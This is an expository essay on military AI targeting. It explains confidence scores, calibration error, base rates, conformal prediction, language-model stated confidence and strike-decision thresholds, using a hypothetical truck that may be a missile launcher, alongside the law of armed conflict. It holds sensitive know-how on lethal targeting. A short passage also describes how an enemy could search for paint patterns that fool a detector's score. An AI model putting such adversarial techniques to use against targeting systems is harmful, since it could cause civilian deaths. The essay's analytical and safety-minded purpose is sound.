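# Confidence levels, transparency and explanation in AI systems whose decisions can kill

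## Lethal decisions and the people who need information about them

Armed forces use software to find, rank and attack targets. Much of the newer software relies on machine learning, in which engineers give a program many examples and the program derives its own rules for telling one kind of thing from another. People often find those rules hard to understand. When the rules fail, a strike can kill people whom nobody had a right to attack. Governments, militaries, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much such a system should report about its own certainty, how fully people should be able to explain its outputs, and who should receive that information.

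In a hypothetical case, a surveillance drone films a truck standing on a road near a village with a long, cylindrical load under a tarpaulin. Software attached to the camera labels the truck "missile launcher" and displays the number 0.92 beside the label. An officer at a distant screen has two minutes to decide whether to strike, because a launcher may fire or drive off. The load could be a launch tube or irrigation pipe.

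The 0.92 is a confidence score, the number a model attaches to an output. Whether it is a true probability depends on the system's calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed frequency. In a well-calibrated system, about 92 of every 100 objects that score 0.92 are what the label claims. If this truck belongs to a farmer, the label is a false positive, a person or object that the system has wrongly identified as a target. The screen doesn't show the officer how well calibrated the system is. It also omits two other things the officer would like to know, the base rate (the share of real launchers among everything the system looks at) and whether there is a distribution shift (a difference between the conditions in which engineers trained and tested the system and those on this road).

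### From detection to strike

The officer's two minutes come late in a long process. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses published military doctrine on this process into four phases. Commanders first set objectives, such as stopping missile fire on a town. Staff then identify targets, draw up lists and choose the means of attack. In this second phase, they decide that missile launchers are a type of object worth searching for. In the third phase, forces carry out the mission, and in the fourth, staff assess what the attack achieved. The phases overlap, and later ones lead back to earlier ones.

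Most of the truck case falls within the third phase. The camera picks up an object, the model assigns it a class and a score, and the software raises an alert because the score exceeds a threshold. The officer compares the alert with other available information, considers who else might be hurt, and approves or refuses the strike. A weapon is launched only after approval. But Blanchard and Bruun point out that, with both kinds of targeting system, decisions about target types can be made much earlier, during design and development. An engineer who set the alert threshold at 0.80 a year earlier helped decide which trucks the officer would be alerted to.

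The software described here is a decision-support system, which finds, ranks or recommends targets for a person who decides. Such systems can describe a scene, predict what will happen in it or recommend an action, and militaries can use them in every phase of an operation. If the same model were connected to a missile on the same drone and set to fire at any launcher that scores above 0.90, the result would be an autonomous weapon system, a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The camera, the model and the score would be the same, but a person would no longer have two minutes to decide.

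A person still made a decision about the autonomous version, but earlier and in general terms, by settling the area, the hours and the type of target. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to uphold the law of armed conflict, stresses that the user of such a weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The user must therefore judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. In one of the paper's examples, which is close to that of the invented truck, a weapon meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over carries a high risk of hitting similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. These problems can arise without artificial intelligence, since even a landmine fits the definition of an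 autonomous weapon.

Most current uses of autonomous weapons involve easier decisions than the truck example. Armed forces typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians, with an operator who supervises and can intervene. The ICRC worries that militaries are loosening those limits.

According to Blanchard and Bruun, the risks of autonomous weapons and decision support differ mainly in how a false positive leads to a death. An autonomous weapon attacks the farmer's truck directly unless something stops it. With decision support, a person must first believe the label and act on it. How much protection this extra step gives depends on that person. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can make the officer a passive approver, and an officer with two minutes and no second source of information has little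 to check the label against.

The boundary between the two kinds can also move during a single engagement. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages by itself. Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, works in a similar way. According to War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a human normally controls the gun and switches it to automatic when more threats arrive than a person can track. The article, by a former Pentagon official, locates human judgement in the commander who authorises the system's use and the operator who turns the switch. That is a fair description of a gun firing at missiles over open sea, but it applies less well to a road near a village, where the facts that matter can change after both people have made their choices. Tan (2026) complained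 in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that the vocabulary also remains unsettled.

### What the law requires of the officer

Three rules of the law of armed conflict apply to the truck. The *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (1977), known as Additional Protocol I, sets them out. The ICRC also regards them as customary law that binds states outside the treaty. In a submission to the United Nations on military AI, the ICRC said that the humans who use a system must comply with the law and that the system itself has no such duty.

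Distinction means that those who fight must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action, through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the moment. A working missile launcher passes this test easily and a load of irrigation pipe fails it. Plenty of trucks lie in between. The ICRC gives the case of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front, which is a military objective only for as long as that use lasts. The model in the truck case sorts by appearance, whereas the legal category also turns on use and timing. A burnt-out launcher might well score 0.92 and still give the officer no lawful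 reason to strike. (The treaty has a separate rule for cases of doubt, which favours civilian status.)

Even if the label is right, the rule of proportionality requires the officer to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The officer must therefore estimate who is in the nearest houses, how far the blast will reach, and how much the loss of one launcher would matter to the enemy today. The score of 0.92 gives no information about any of these, and neither would a score of 1.00. Some militaries also use numbers in this assessment, including a "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a figure for expected civilian deaths. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), a policy note from the Dutch research institute HCSS, warns that the speed and scale of decision-support systems may worsen the risks of reducing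 this judgement to figures. The note does not measure this effect, but it is plausible that seeing one precise-looking number on a screen encourages people to use another.

The rule on precautions governs how the officer uses the two minutes. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm as low as feasible, and call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. They must also warn civilians where circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable at the time, given military and humanitarian considerations. It may be feasible for the officer to make a second pass with the camera, radio a unit that can see the road, or wait until the truck has left the village.

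The ICRC holds that the rules may require an attacker to choose another feasible weapon or method over an autonomous weapon that acts too fast for anyone to intervene, if the alternative would allow intervention and so reduce the harm. The same reasoning seems to apply to decision-support systems. If the drone could safely watch the truck for another ten minutes without the launcher escaping or firing, the officer would struggle to defend deciding in two.

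### Who needs information, and when

The officer is one of several people with a claim to information about the system, and the others need it at quite different times.

| Who | When | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and tester | Before approval, over months or years | How often the system mistakes ordinary trucks for launchers, and in what terrain, light and weather |
| Commander | Before the mission, over hours or days | Whether it works in this area against this enemy, and what limits to set on its use |
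| Operator | At the decision, in two minutes | Whether to rely on this label for this truck, and what to check first |
| Investigator | Afterwards, over weeks or years | Which version of the model ran, what the camera recorded, what the screen showed, who approved the strike |
| The public and those harmed | Before use, in general; after a death, in detail | What rules govern the system, whether the strike was a mistake, and who answers for it |

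Lawyers work alongside the testers because Additional Protocol I obliges states to determine whether a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances. The ICRC argues that these lawyers must be able to anticipate how an autonomous weapon will operate, and must review it again if the way it selects or engages targets changes, for instance because its software keeps learning.

The ICRC says more specifically that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon should understand what its sensors measure, what pattern of signals counts as a target, how darkness or bad weather affects it, and how it reacts when an enemy tries to deceive it. The paper compares this with precision-guided bombs. Whoever orders a strike with a laser-guided bomb, for example, has to know that smoke can block the laser. A commander planning to use a model to search for launchers would likewise want to know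 whether it can detect one under a tarpaulin.

No single document or display can meet all these needs. A test report hundreds of pages long might show that the system confuses pipe trucks with launchers at dusk, and the commander can then forbid its use at dusk. The operator cannot read the report in two minutes, and reading it would not reveal what is under this particular tarpaulin. A screen with a label and a score may suit a hurried officer, but an investigator will learn little from a screenshot that lacks the model version and the raw video, which the officer had no reason to look at.

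Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguishes explanations that people consult after the event from displays that help them understand what a system is doing in real time, and judges the displays arguably more valuable during operations. She also finds that most existing tools for explaining machine learning make sense only to specialists, and that in combat an explanation may add to the workload of someone with little time to read it. A number alone also leaves questions open. Puscas asks whether an 87 per cent probability that a target is legitimate is enough to engage, and what the other 13 per cent means, and the officer with 0.92 faces the same questions.

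The public's need for an explanation can conflict with the military's need for secrecy, and better design will not remove that conflict. A grieving family may want to know exactly why the software classified a truck as a launcher. If the model relies on the shape of the rear axle, publishing that fact would show the enemy what to disguise. Someone has to decide what to release, to whom and after how long, and the armed force that made the strike has an obvious stake in that decision.

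### Terms for different kinds of information

Discussions of military AI often conflate several ideas, most of all under the word "transparency". *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a policy paper on the subject, finds that people use the word to cover explainability, interpretability, understandability, predictability and reliability. The truck example helps to separate these terms.

- Confidence is the 0.92, the strength with which the model favours the label "missile launcher" for this truck.
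- An explanation is an account of why the system gave that output, for instance that the long cylinder on the truck's bed raised the score.
- Transparency is the availability of information about the system's design, data, limits and use to those entitled to it, such as a commander who can learn that the training images contained no pipe trucks.
- Predictability is the degree to which people can anticipate the system's behaviour and effects before use, including what it will do when it first meets a truck under a tarpaulin.
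- Reliability is the consistency with which the system performs as intended in stated conditions, for example in telling launchers from other trucks by day on open roads.
- Traceability is the ability to reconstruct afterwards the data, the model version and the human steps that led to the label and the strike.

A system can have one of these properties and lack the next. Software that labels every long truck a launcher is entirely predictable but useless. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) asks that a military system do what people expect and do so for intelligible reasons. The second requirement is hard to verify because an explanation can be clear and wrong. Suppose the display highlights the cylinder, but the model reacted to the dirt road because the launchers in its training data were mostly on dirt roads. That explanation would reassure the officer, but it lacks faithfulness,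 the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output.

### Medicine and transport

Software in hospitals and vehicles can kill too, as when a program misses the signs of a deadly infection or an automated car fails to brake. Nobody built those systems to kill, so any death they cause counts as a failure, and investigators can start from that fact. A missile that kills the crew of a mobile launcher has done what its makers intended, but the same strike is a disaster if the men in the truck were farmers. A count of deaths therefore cannot measure a weapon's errors until somebody establishes who the dead were, which may be impossible in territory the attacker does not control.

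In war, an enemy also tries to make the system fail. The ICRC names hacking, false signals and other countermeasures, which peacetime systems face to a lesser degree, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict. Good results from a hospital or a motorway are therefore weak evidence that a targeting system will perform well. They are better evidence about the human operator, and Puscas draws on vehicle automation for that purpose because drivers and weapon operators both have to supervise a machine and sometimes take over from it.

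## What a confidence level means and when it misleads

The 0.92 on the officer's screen may not be a probability, because people use the word "confidence" for three different quantities. A raw score is the number the model's final calculation produces. A calibrated probability is a score that matches how often outputs with that score are right. Statistical confidence applies to an error rate estimated from a test, not to the identification of a single vehicle. If testers run the software on 200 vehicles and count ten errors, they can state with 95 per cent confidence that the true error rate is between about 3 and 9 per cent. This means that if they repeated the test many times, about 95 per cent of the ranges they calculated this way would contain the true rate. A supplier who advertises "95 per cent confidence" might mean any of the three.

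The officer's number starts as a raw score. An image classifier computes one number, called a logit, for each possible label. A formula called softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. The software displays the largest of these. If the truck's logits are 2.44 for "missile launcher" and 0 for "other truck", softmax gives 0.92 and 0.08. This calculation doesn't use any record of how often such labels are right, so someone has to compare scores with outcomes before treating 0.92 as the probability that the truck is a missile launcher.

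### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as an exact match of this kind at every possible score. Testers can't check this directly, because scores vary continuously and hardly any two outputs share exactly the same one. They sort the outputs into bins and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct labels. The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which weights each bin's gap by the number of outputs in it:

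ECE = sum over bins of (n_b / N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

Here n_b is the number of outputs in a bin and N is the total. The invented figures below describe 1,000 alerts from a test in which half of all the vehicles were launchers. Each alert is a vehicle that the software labelled "missile launcher".

| Score | Alerts | Mean confidence | Real launchers | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
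| 0.50 to 0.70 | 500 | 0.60 | 290 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| 0.70 to 0.90 | 300 | 0.80 | 228 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| 0.90 to 1.00 | 200 | 0.95 | 150 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.040 |

The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.062, an average error of about six points. In the top bin, which includes the officer's truck, the mean score was 0.95 but only three in four alerts were launchers. The average error is much smaller than the error in that bin because half the alerts scored below 0.70, and few officers would strike on those. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.20 here.

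ECE has other weaknesses. It changes with the choice of bins, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) warns that estimates of it can be strongly biased. A useless system can also have a perfect ECE. If the software gave all 1,000 alerts a score of 0.668, the overall share of launchers among them, its ECE would be zero, but the officer could not use the scores to tell good alerts from bad ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point and sets ECE beside the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each confidence and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A wrong label at 0.92 adds 0.846 to the sum before averaging, and a right one adds 0.006. A system can also improve its Brier score by being right more often, so a better score doesn't necessarily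 mean better calibration.

Engineers can often repair a consistent gap after training. In temperature scaling, they divide every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax step. They choose T to fit the outcomes on labelled images kept out of training. With T = 2, the truck's logits become 1.22 and 0, and its score drops from 0.92 to 0.77. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest, so the label doesn't change and temperature scaling can't correct a misidentification.

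The correction works well on familiar images. Guo and colleagues tested it on a 110-layer network, using a standard collection of small colour pictures in 100 classes, and it cut the ECE from 16.53 to 1.26 per cent. A correction with far more adjustable values raised the ECE to 25.49 per cent because it overfitted the held-out images. They suggest that the network's original scores were too high because, once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, further training can still reduce the penalty it minimises by raising the scores. They also found that larger networks were worse calibrated. Minderer and colleagues later found several newer designs that were both highly accurate and well calibrated, so a buyer can't infer calibration from a model's size or accuracy and has to measure it.

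### Base rates and repeated evidence

Guo and colleagues assume that the images used to fit the correction come from the same distribution as the images the system later classifies. This assumption fails if launchers are rarer on the road than in the images used for fitting, even if every vehicle looks the same as it did in the test.

Suppose the software has 95 per cent sensitivity, so that it flags 95 of every 100 launchers, and 95 per cent specificity, so that it leaves 95 of every 100 other trucks unflagged. Around the village, one truck in 100 is a launcher. Among 10,000 trucks there are then 100 launchers, of which the software flags 95, and 9,900 other trucks, of which it flags 495. The officer receives 590 alerts and 95 of them are real:

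P(launcher | flag) = (0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

A test report could truthfully call this software 95 per cent accurate even though about five in six of the trucks it flags are not launchers. If one truck in ten were a launcher, instead of one in 100, 68 per cent of the flagged trucks would be launchers. To make even half the alerts correct at one in 100, the engineers would have to raise specificity to about 99 per cent.

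The same arithmetic applies to scores. The test had equal numbers of launchers and ordinary trucks, and the table's top bin contained three launchers for each ordinary truck. On a road with 99 ordinary trucks for each launcher, the ratio in that bin becomes 3 to 99, if launchers and ordinary trucks each score as they did in the test. A truck that scores in the top bin then has about a 3 per cent probability of being a launcher. The base rate is also an estimate, and nobody can get it from the image. If a radar tracked a missile back to this road ten minutes ago, launchers make up a much larger share of the trucks there than they did yesterday.

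The officer might look for a second source. If that source is a sensor that is just as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, it will also flag about 90 of the 95 detected launchers, but only about 25 of the 495 false alarms. A truck that both sensors flag is therefore a launcher 78 per cent of the time. If the second source is a message from another headquarters that merely repeats the first alert, the probability is still 16 per cent, even though the officer now has two reports that agree.

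Most real cases lie in between. Two models may have learned from the same images, or a camera and a radar may both respond to a long metal cylinder, whether it holds a missile or water. If the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the probability is about 27 per cent. A program that treats the sources as independent will display 78 per cent in all these cases. To correct for this, the program needs a record of where each item came from, and somebody has to test how often the sources fail together.

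### Camouflage, weather and other unfamiliar conditions

Changes in how vehicles look are harder to correct for than changes in how common they are. Softmax scores for the known labels always add up to 1. A farm machine absent from the training images still gets a score for "missile launcher" and a score for "other truck", and one of these must be at least 0.5. Networks also learn features that happened to accompany a label in training. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the example of a model that misclassifies vehicles because of noise in the image rather than their shape. When an unfamiliar picture contains such a feature, the score can be as high as it would be for a familiar one.

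*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in satellite and aerial images. The researchers used clean images to fit a simple classifier to each of 16 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, then tested the classifiers on images with simulated cloud, motion blur and sensor noise at five levels of severity. Almost every model was overconfident, meaning that its average confidence exceeded its accuracy, and the excess grew as the images got worse. Under the heaviest cloud, mean accuracy fell to 0.15 and the models were still overconfident.

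Temperature scaling did not help. At the middle level of cloud, encoders trained on satellite or aerial images had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400 before the correction and 0.403 after it. The engineers had fitted the temperature on clean images, so it did not account for the effect of cloud. A classifier based on a Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

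Lehmann and colleagues also noticed that the encoders whose representations changed least as the images degraded tended to have the largest increases in calibration error. They hypothesize that when the representation hardly changes, nothing prompts the classifier to lower its score, but they found only a correlation. The images weren't military and the weather was simulated, so the figures can't be applied to a targeting system. But the failure of a correction fitted on clean data is a more general problem.

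*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) finds that current-generation image models tend to be underconfident, and that their ECE falls as image corruption gets worse. But an underconfident model's calibration error can fall while it makes more mistakes. For example, a model might have an average confidence of 70 per cent and be right 85 per cent of the time. If bad weather cuts its accuracy to 72 per cent and its confidence doesn't change, its calibration error shrinks from 15 points to 2 while its mistakes nearly double. Minderer and colleagues found that calibration error generally rose under shift, though more slowly in some newer designs. The direction of the error depends on the model, so testers have to measure it on the model the military intends to use, in the conditions the military expects.

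Camouflage is a deliberate distribution shift. Stein, Eker and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO and Radboud University trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle (*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, 2026). They tested it on 303 real photographs of seven of those types under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers. Performance fell from 86.6 to 56.8 on a 100-point measure that combines correct naming with correct location. Most of the vehicles were close to the camera and plainly visible. The detector mainly confused similar types when branches and nets covered their distinguishing parts.

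Stein and colleagues recovered some of the loss by using image-generating software to paint camouflage onto the training pictures, which raised the result to 69.9. Even crude black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. But the method that worked best overall lowered performance on multi-spectral covers from 75.4 to 70.9. They attributed this to the image software, which had probably learned little about such specialised covers and painted them unconvincingly. When they tuned the software beforehand on 14 pictures of real ones, the result rose to 76.5. The remedy may therefore require at least a few real pictures when the camouflage is unusual. The test set was small, and the experiment measured detection rather than confidence, so it doesn't show whether the detector's scores fell along with its performance, which is what the officer would most want to know.

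An enemy can also attack the score. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes a method in which the attacker approximates how a detector responds to painted vehicles, then searches for the pattern with the lowest detection score. An attacker could presumably use the same kind of search to find a pattern that gives a decoy or a civilian truck a high score. Calibration on past images does not protect against this, because the enemy chose the new image for its effect on the score.

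### Conformal prediction and abstention

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, say that such systems should be able to indicate when their confidence is low and should not simply freeze. Engineers have two main techniques for this.

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels. The engineer picks an acceptable error rate, alpha, say 0.05, and sets aside 99 labelled vehicles that were not used in training. For each one, the engineer computes 1 minus the score the model gave to the correct label, so a high value means the model scored the correct label low. The engineer then sorts the 99 values and takes the 95th smallest. With n vehicles, the rank is (n + 1) × (1 − alpha), rounded up. If that value is 0.95, the set for each new vehicle includes every label that scores at least 1 − 0.95, or 0.05. If the model gives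 the officer's truck 0.92 for "missile launcher", 0.06 for "pipe truck" and 0.02 for "fuel tanker", the set is {missile launcher, pipe truck}, and the officer can see that the truck may be carrying pipes.

The method guarantees that the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − alpha, provided the data are exchangeable, meaning that the 99 vehicles and the new one would be equally likely to turn up in any order. The new vehicle's value is then equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95. The guarantee holds however badly calibrated the model is, though a poor model will tend to produce long and unhelpful sets.

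This guarantee is an average over vehicles and may not hold for a particular kind of truck. Suppose nine trucks in ten have open loads, and the set contains the truth for 99 per cent of them. The rest have their loads under tarpaulins, and for them the set contains the truth only 59 per cent of the time. The overall rate is 95 per cent, as promised, but it overstates how reliable the set is when the officer is looking at a covered truck.

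A system can also meet its guarantee while missing every rare target. If one truck in 100 is a launcher, the system could leave "missile launcher" out of every set and still be right 99 per cent of the time. Engineers can calibrate each type of vehicle separately, so that the guarantee holds for both launchers and ordinary trucks. But 5 per cent of ordinary trucks may still get a set that omits the truth. With 99 ordinary trucks for every launcher, those errors could outnumber the launchers by about five to one, which is the base-rate problem again. The guarantee also no longer holds if the enemy changes its covers after the engineers collect their calibration examples, because the new trucks are not exchangeable with the old ones.

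In selective prediction, the software abstains from labelling an image when its confidence falls below a set level. The right level depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Abstention removes errors only if they tend to have low confidence scores, and Lehmann and colleagues found that under shift they often don't. Discarding the least confident 10 per cent of outputs improved accuracy less as the images degraded, until there was no gain, and for the most overconfident encoders it reduced accuracy. On average, about 10 per cent of test images combined a large change in the internal representation with a wrong label and high confidence, and no rule based on the confidence score would have caught those. A better trigger for abstention may be a separate measure of how far an image lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. Lehmann and colleagues recommend examining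 that representation, but leave open whether doing so would lead to better-calibrated predictions.

### Confidence stated by language models

Decision-support software could also include a large language model that summarises reports about the truck and adds, when asked, that it is 90 per cent sure. The model generates that figure as text, just as it generates the rest of the summary. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they do. Experiments support this for some models much more than for others.

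*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11 models, released in 2024 and 2025, on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88 per cent, and they were right 79 per cent of the time. The error depended heavily on difficulty. In one set, the models had to guess a person's age at death from their sex and current age, and give the chance that the guess was close. Official life tables supplied the true probabilities. When "close" meant within one year, stated confidence averaged 34.2 per cent, while the true probability averaged 9.6 per cent. When it meant within 20 years, the models were underconfident, with average stated confidence of 80.5 per cent and an average true probability of 92.0 per cent.

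Five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did far better on these questions than six ordinary chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037 against 0.150, and their stated confidence correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 against 0.48). This is hard to reconcile with the view that stated confidence is only borrowed phrasing. But the models may have seen the life tables in training, and nobody publishes a comparable table for trucks near a front line.

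*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25 per cent confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. *ConfidenceBench* stresses that its most accurate model was not its best calibrated, but both had a reported score of 0.103, so the comparison shows little. The human baseline is also weak, because it comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question and scored 0.105. The spread between models is a more solid result. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was among Google's newest models, and it gave nearly all its answers a confidence either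 near 25 per cent or above 80 per cent.

Small models need particular caution because a military might want to run one on a portable computer in the field. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for their confidence as a percentage, give a figure close to the maximum whether they are right or wrong. A measure based on the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words separates right answers from wrong ones considerably better. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which stated confidence was more reliable than those probabilities. Both findings can be true, because stated confidence can be closer to accuracy on average and still be poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

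*Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) traces inflated confidence in two models, tested on three datasets, to a small group of components in the middle and later layers. Intervening on those components substantially improved calibration. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds an internal signal that tracks accuracy well but is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states (the cosine similarity between the two directions is below 0.04, where 0 means no overlap). A model's internals may therefore support a better confidence estimate than the one in its text, but extracting that estimate requires access that commercial suppliers often withhold.

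ConfidenceBench and the study by Michael and colleagues both used questions with known answers and asked models to state their confidence as a number. If a model writes "highly likely" instead, testers can't check its calibration until someone decides what frequency the phrase stands for. Neither study shows how these models perform on conflicting, incomplete or deliberately false reports about a target.

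### What an adequate confidence report would contain

For the truck, using the invented figures above, an adequate report would include the following.

- The kind of number on display: a raw score of 0.92 from a named model version, with a note of whether anyone has calibrated it and on what images.
- The record of similar scores: 150 of 200 test alerts above 0.90 were launchers, a rate of 75 per cent, with a statistical range of about 69 to 80 per cent.
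- The base rate: half the test vehicles were launchers. If one truck in 100 is a launcher here, the probability is about 3 per cent, and if one in ten is, about 25 per cent. The report should name whoever made the local estimate and what it rests on.
- The conditions: how many test vehicles had covered loads, how the system did on those alone, and a warning, calculated separately from the score, if this image differs from the training data.
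- The alternatives: the labels that the system has not ruled out, and how often it abstains in conditions like these.
- The sources: which sensors and reports contributed, and which of them share an origin.

Most of this should go to the commander before the mission, because an officer with two minutes can't work through six items. The officer's screen could show the range of 3 to 25 per cent, say that it comes from a single camera, and mention the possibility of pipes. Even that range assumes that covered trucks score much like the ones in the test. If the test included only a dozen covered trucks, the screen should show "not tested in these conditions" instead of a number.

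## How much confidence a lethal decision needs

Suppose the officer's screen shows a reliable probability of 0.92. The officer still has to decide whether that is high enough to fire. In decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, the answer depends on how good a correct strike would be and how bad a wrong one would be.

### The threshold formula

Let p be the probability that the truck is a launcher, B the benefit of destroying a real launcher, and C the cost of killing a farmer by mistake. Assume for now that holding fire gains and loses nothing. The average value of a strike is then

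pB − (1 − p)C

and this is positive only if

p > C / (B + C)

If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a right one is good (C = 9B), the threshold is 0.90, and an officer with 0.92 confidence may fire. If a wrong strike is 99 times as bad (C = 99B), the threshold is 0.99, and an officer with the same confidence must hold fire.

Small calibration errors matter a great deal when the required confidence is this high. A commander who accepts C = 99B, and so permits strikes only at 0.99, expects ten wrong strikes in every 1,000, and the benefit of the 990 right ones exactly balances the harm of those ten. If outputs marked 0.99 are right only 90 per cent of the time, this nine-point error raises the number of wrong strikes tenfold, to 100 in every 1,000. The total is then 900B − 9,900B, or −9,000B, so the average net harm per strike is nine times the benefit of a right strike.

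Some people reject the formula because it puts a value on lives. It needs only the ratio of C to B, though, and anyone who permits strikes below certainty can be asked to defend the ratio that the permission implies. A rule of "fire at 0.90" accepts one wrong strike for every nine right ones. The objection is stronger when B is very large. If the launcher is about to fire on a crowded town, a planner might set B at ten times C, which lowers the threshold to about 0.09. The formula would then approve a strike on a truck that has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to a farmer. Few people would accept that, and the rule of distinction doesn't allow it. The farmer's claim not to be attacked seems to limit what the calculation may approve, rather than count as one more harm within it.

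The assumption that holding fire does no harm is also doubtful, because a launcher that escapes can kill people. If L is the harm from leaving a real launcher alone, the threshold becomes C / (B + L + C). With C = 99B and L = 24B, the threshold falls from 0.99 to about 0.80. The planner must not count the same lives in both B and L, and must reduce L to allow for the chance that the launcher never fires or that air defences stop the missile. Many philosophers hold that killing someone is worse than failing to prevent a death. On that view, C should be larger than L even if the number of dead is the same.

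A strike may also kill people nearby, whether or not the label is right. If that harm is D, the threshold rises to (C + D) / (B + C). With C = 9B and D half of B, it is 0.95. Once D is as large as B, the strike isn't justified even when the target is certain, so a more accurate classifier wouldn't change the decision.

### Striking compared with looking longer

The formula compares striking with doing nothing, but the officer can often keep watching. With C = 9B and p = 0.92, as before, striking now is worth 0.92B − 0.72B, or 0.20B. Suppose that ten more minutes of watching would show whether the truck is a launcher, but that a real launcher has a 30 per cent chance of driving away first. The officer would then strike only real launchers and would catch 70 per cent of them, which is worth 0.92 × 0.70 × B, or about 0.64B. Watching is therefore about three times as valuable as striking now,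 even though 0.92 is above the threshold. Watching remains better unless the chance of escape exceeds about 78 per cent.

These figures make the delay look better than it is, since ten minutes may not settle the matter and the launcher might fire in the meantime. But a probability above C / (B + C) only means that striking is better than never striking. Software that turns the label green at 0.90 leaves out the comparison the officer most needs, between striking now and waiting.

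A display can prompt the officer to look again. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, Anneken, Burkart and colleagues (2025) present a schematic screen for a submarine's periscope. When the model's scores for a fishing boat don't clearly favour "military" or "civilian", a warning tells the operator that the software needs help classifying it. The white paper comes from the sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, so a supplier has an interest in the design. The warning also catches errors only if the model gives its wrong classifications low scores, and under unfamiliar conditions it often gives them high ones.

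### Whether higher stakes demand more evidence

Philosophers of science have long argued about how the consequences of error should affect the evidence required. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner pointed out that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. He would want stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers call the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one inductive risk.

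Heather Douglas found the same danger earlier in the research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same liver slides from rats exposed to the pollutant dioxin and disagreed about which growths were cancerous. A pathologist who counts the borderline growths as cancer will raise more false alarms and miss fewer real dangers. The people who label training pictures for a targeting system face a similar choice with every blurred truck, and their choices affect the 0.92 before an officer sees it.

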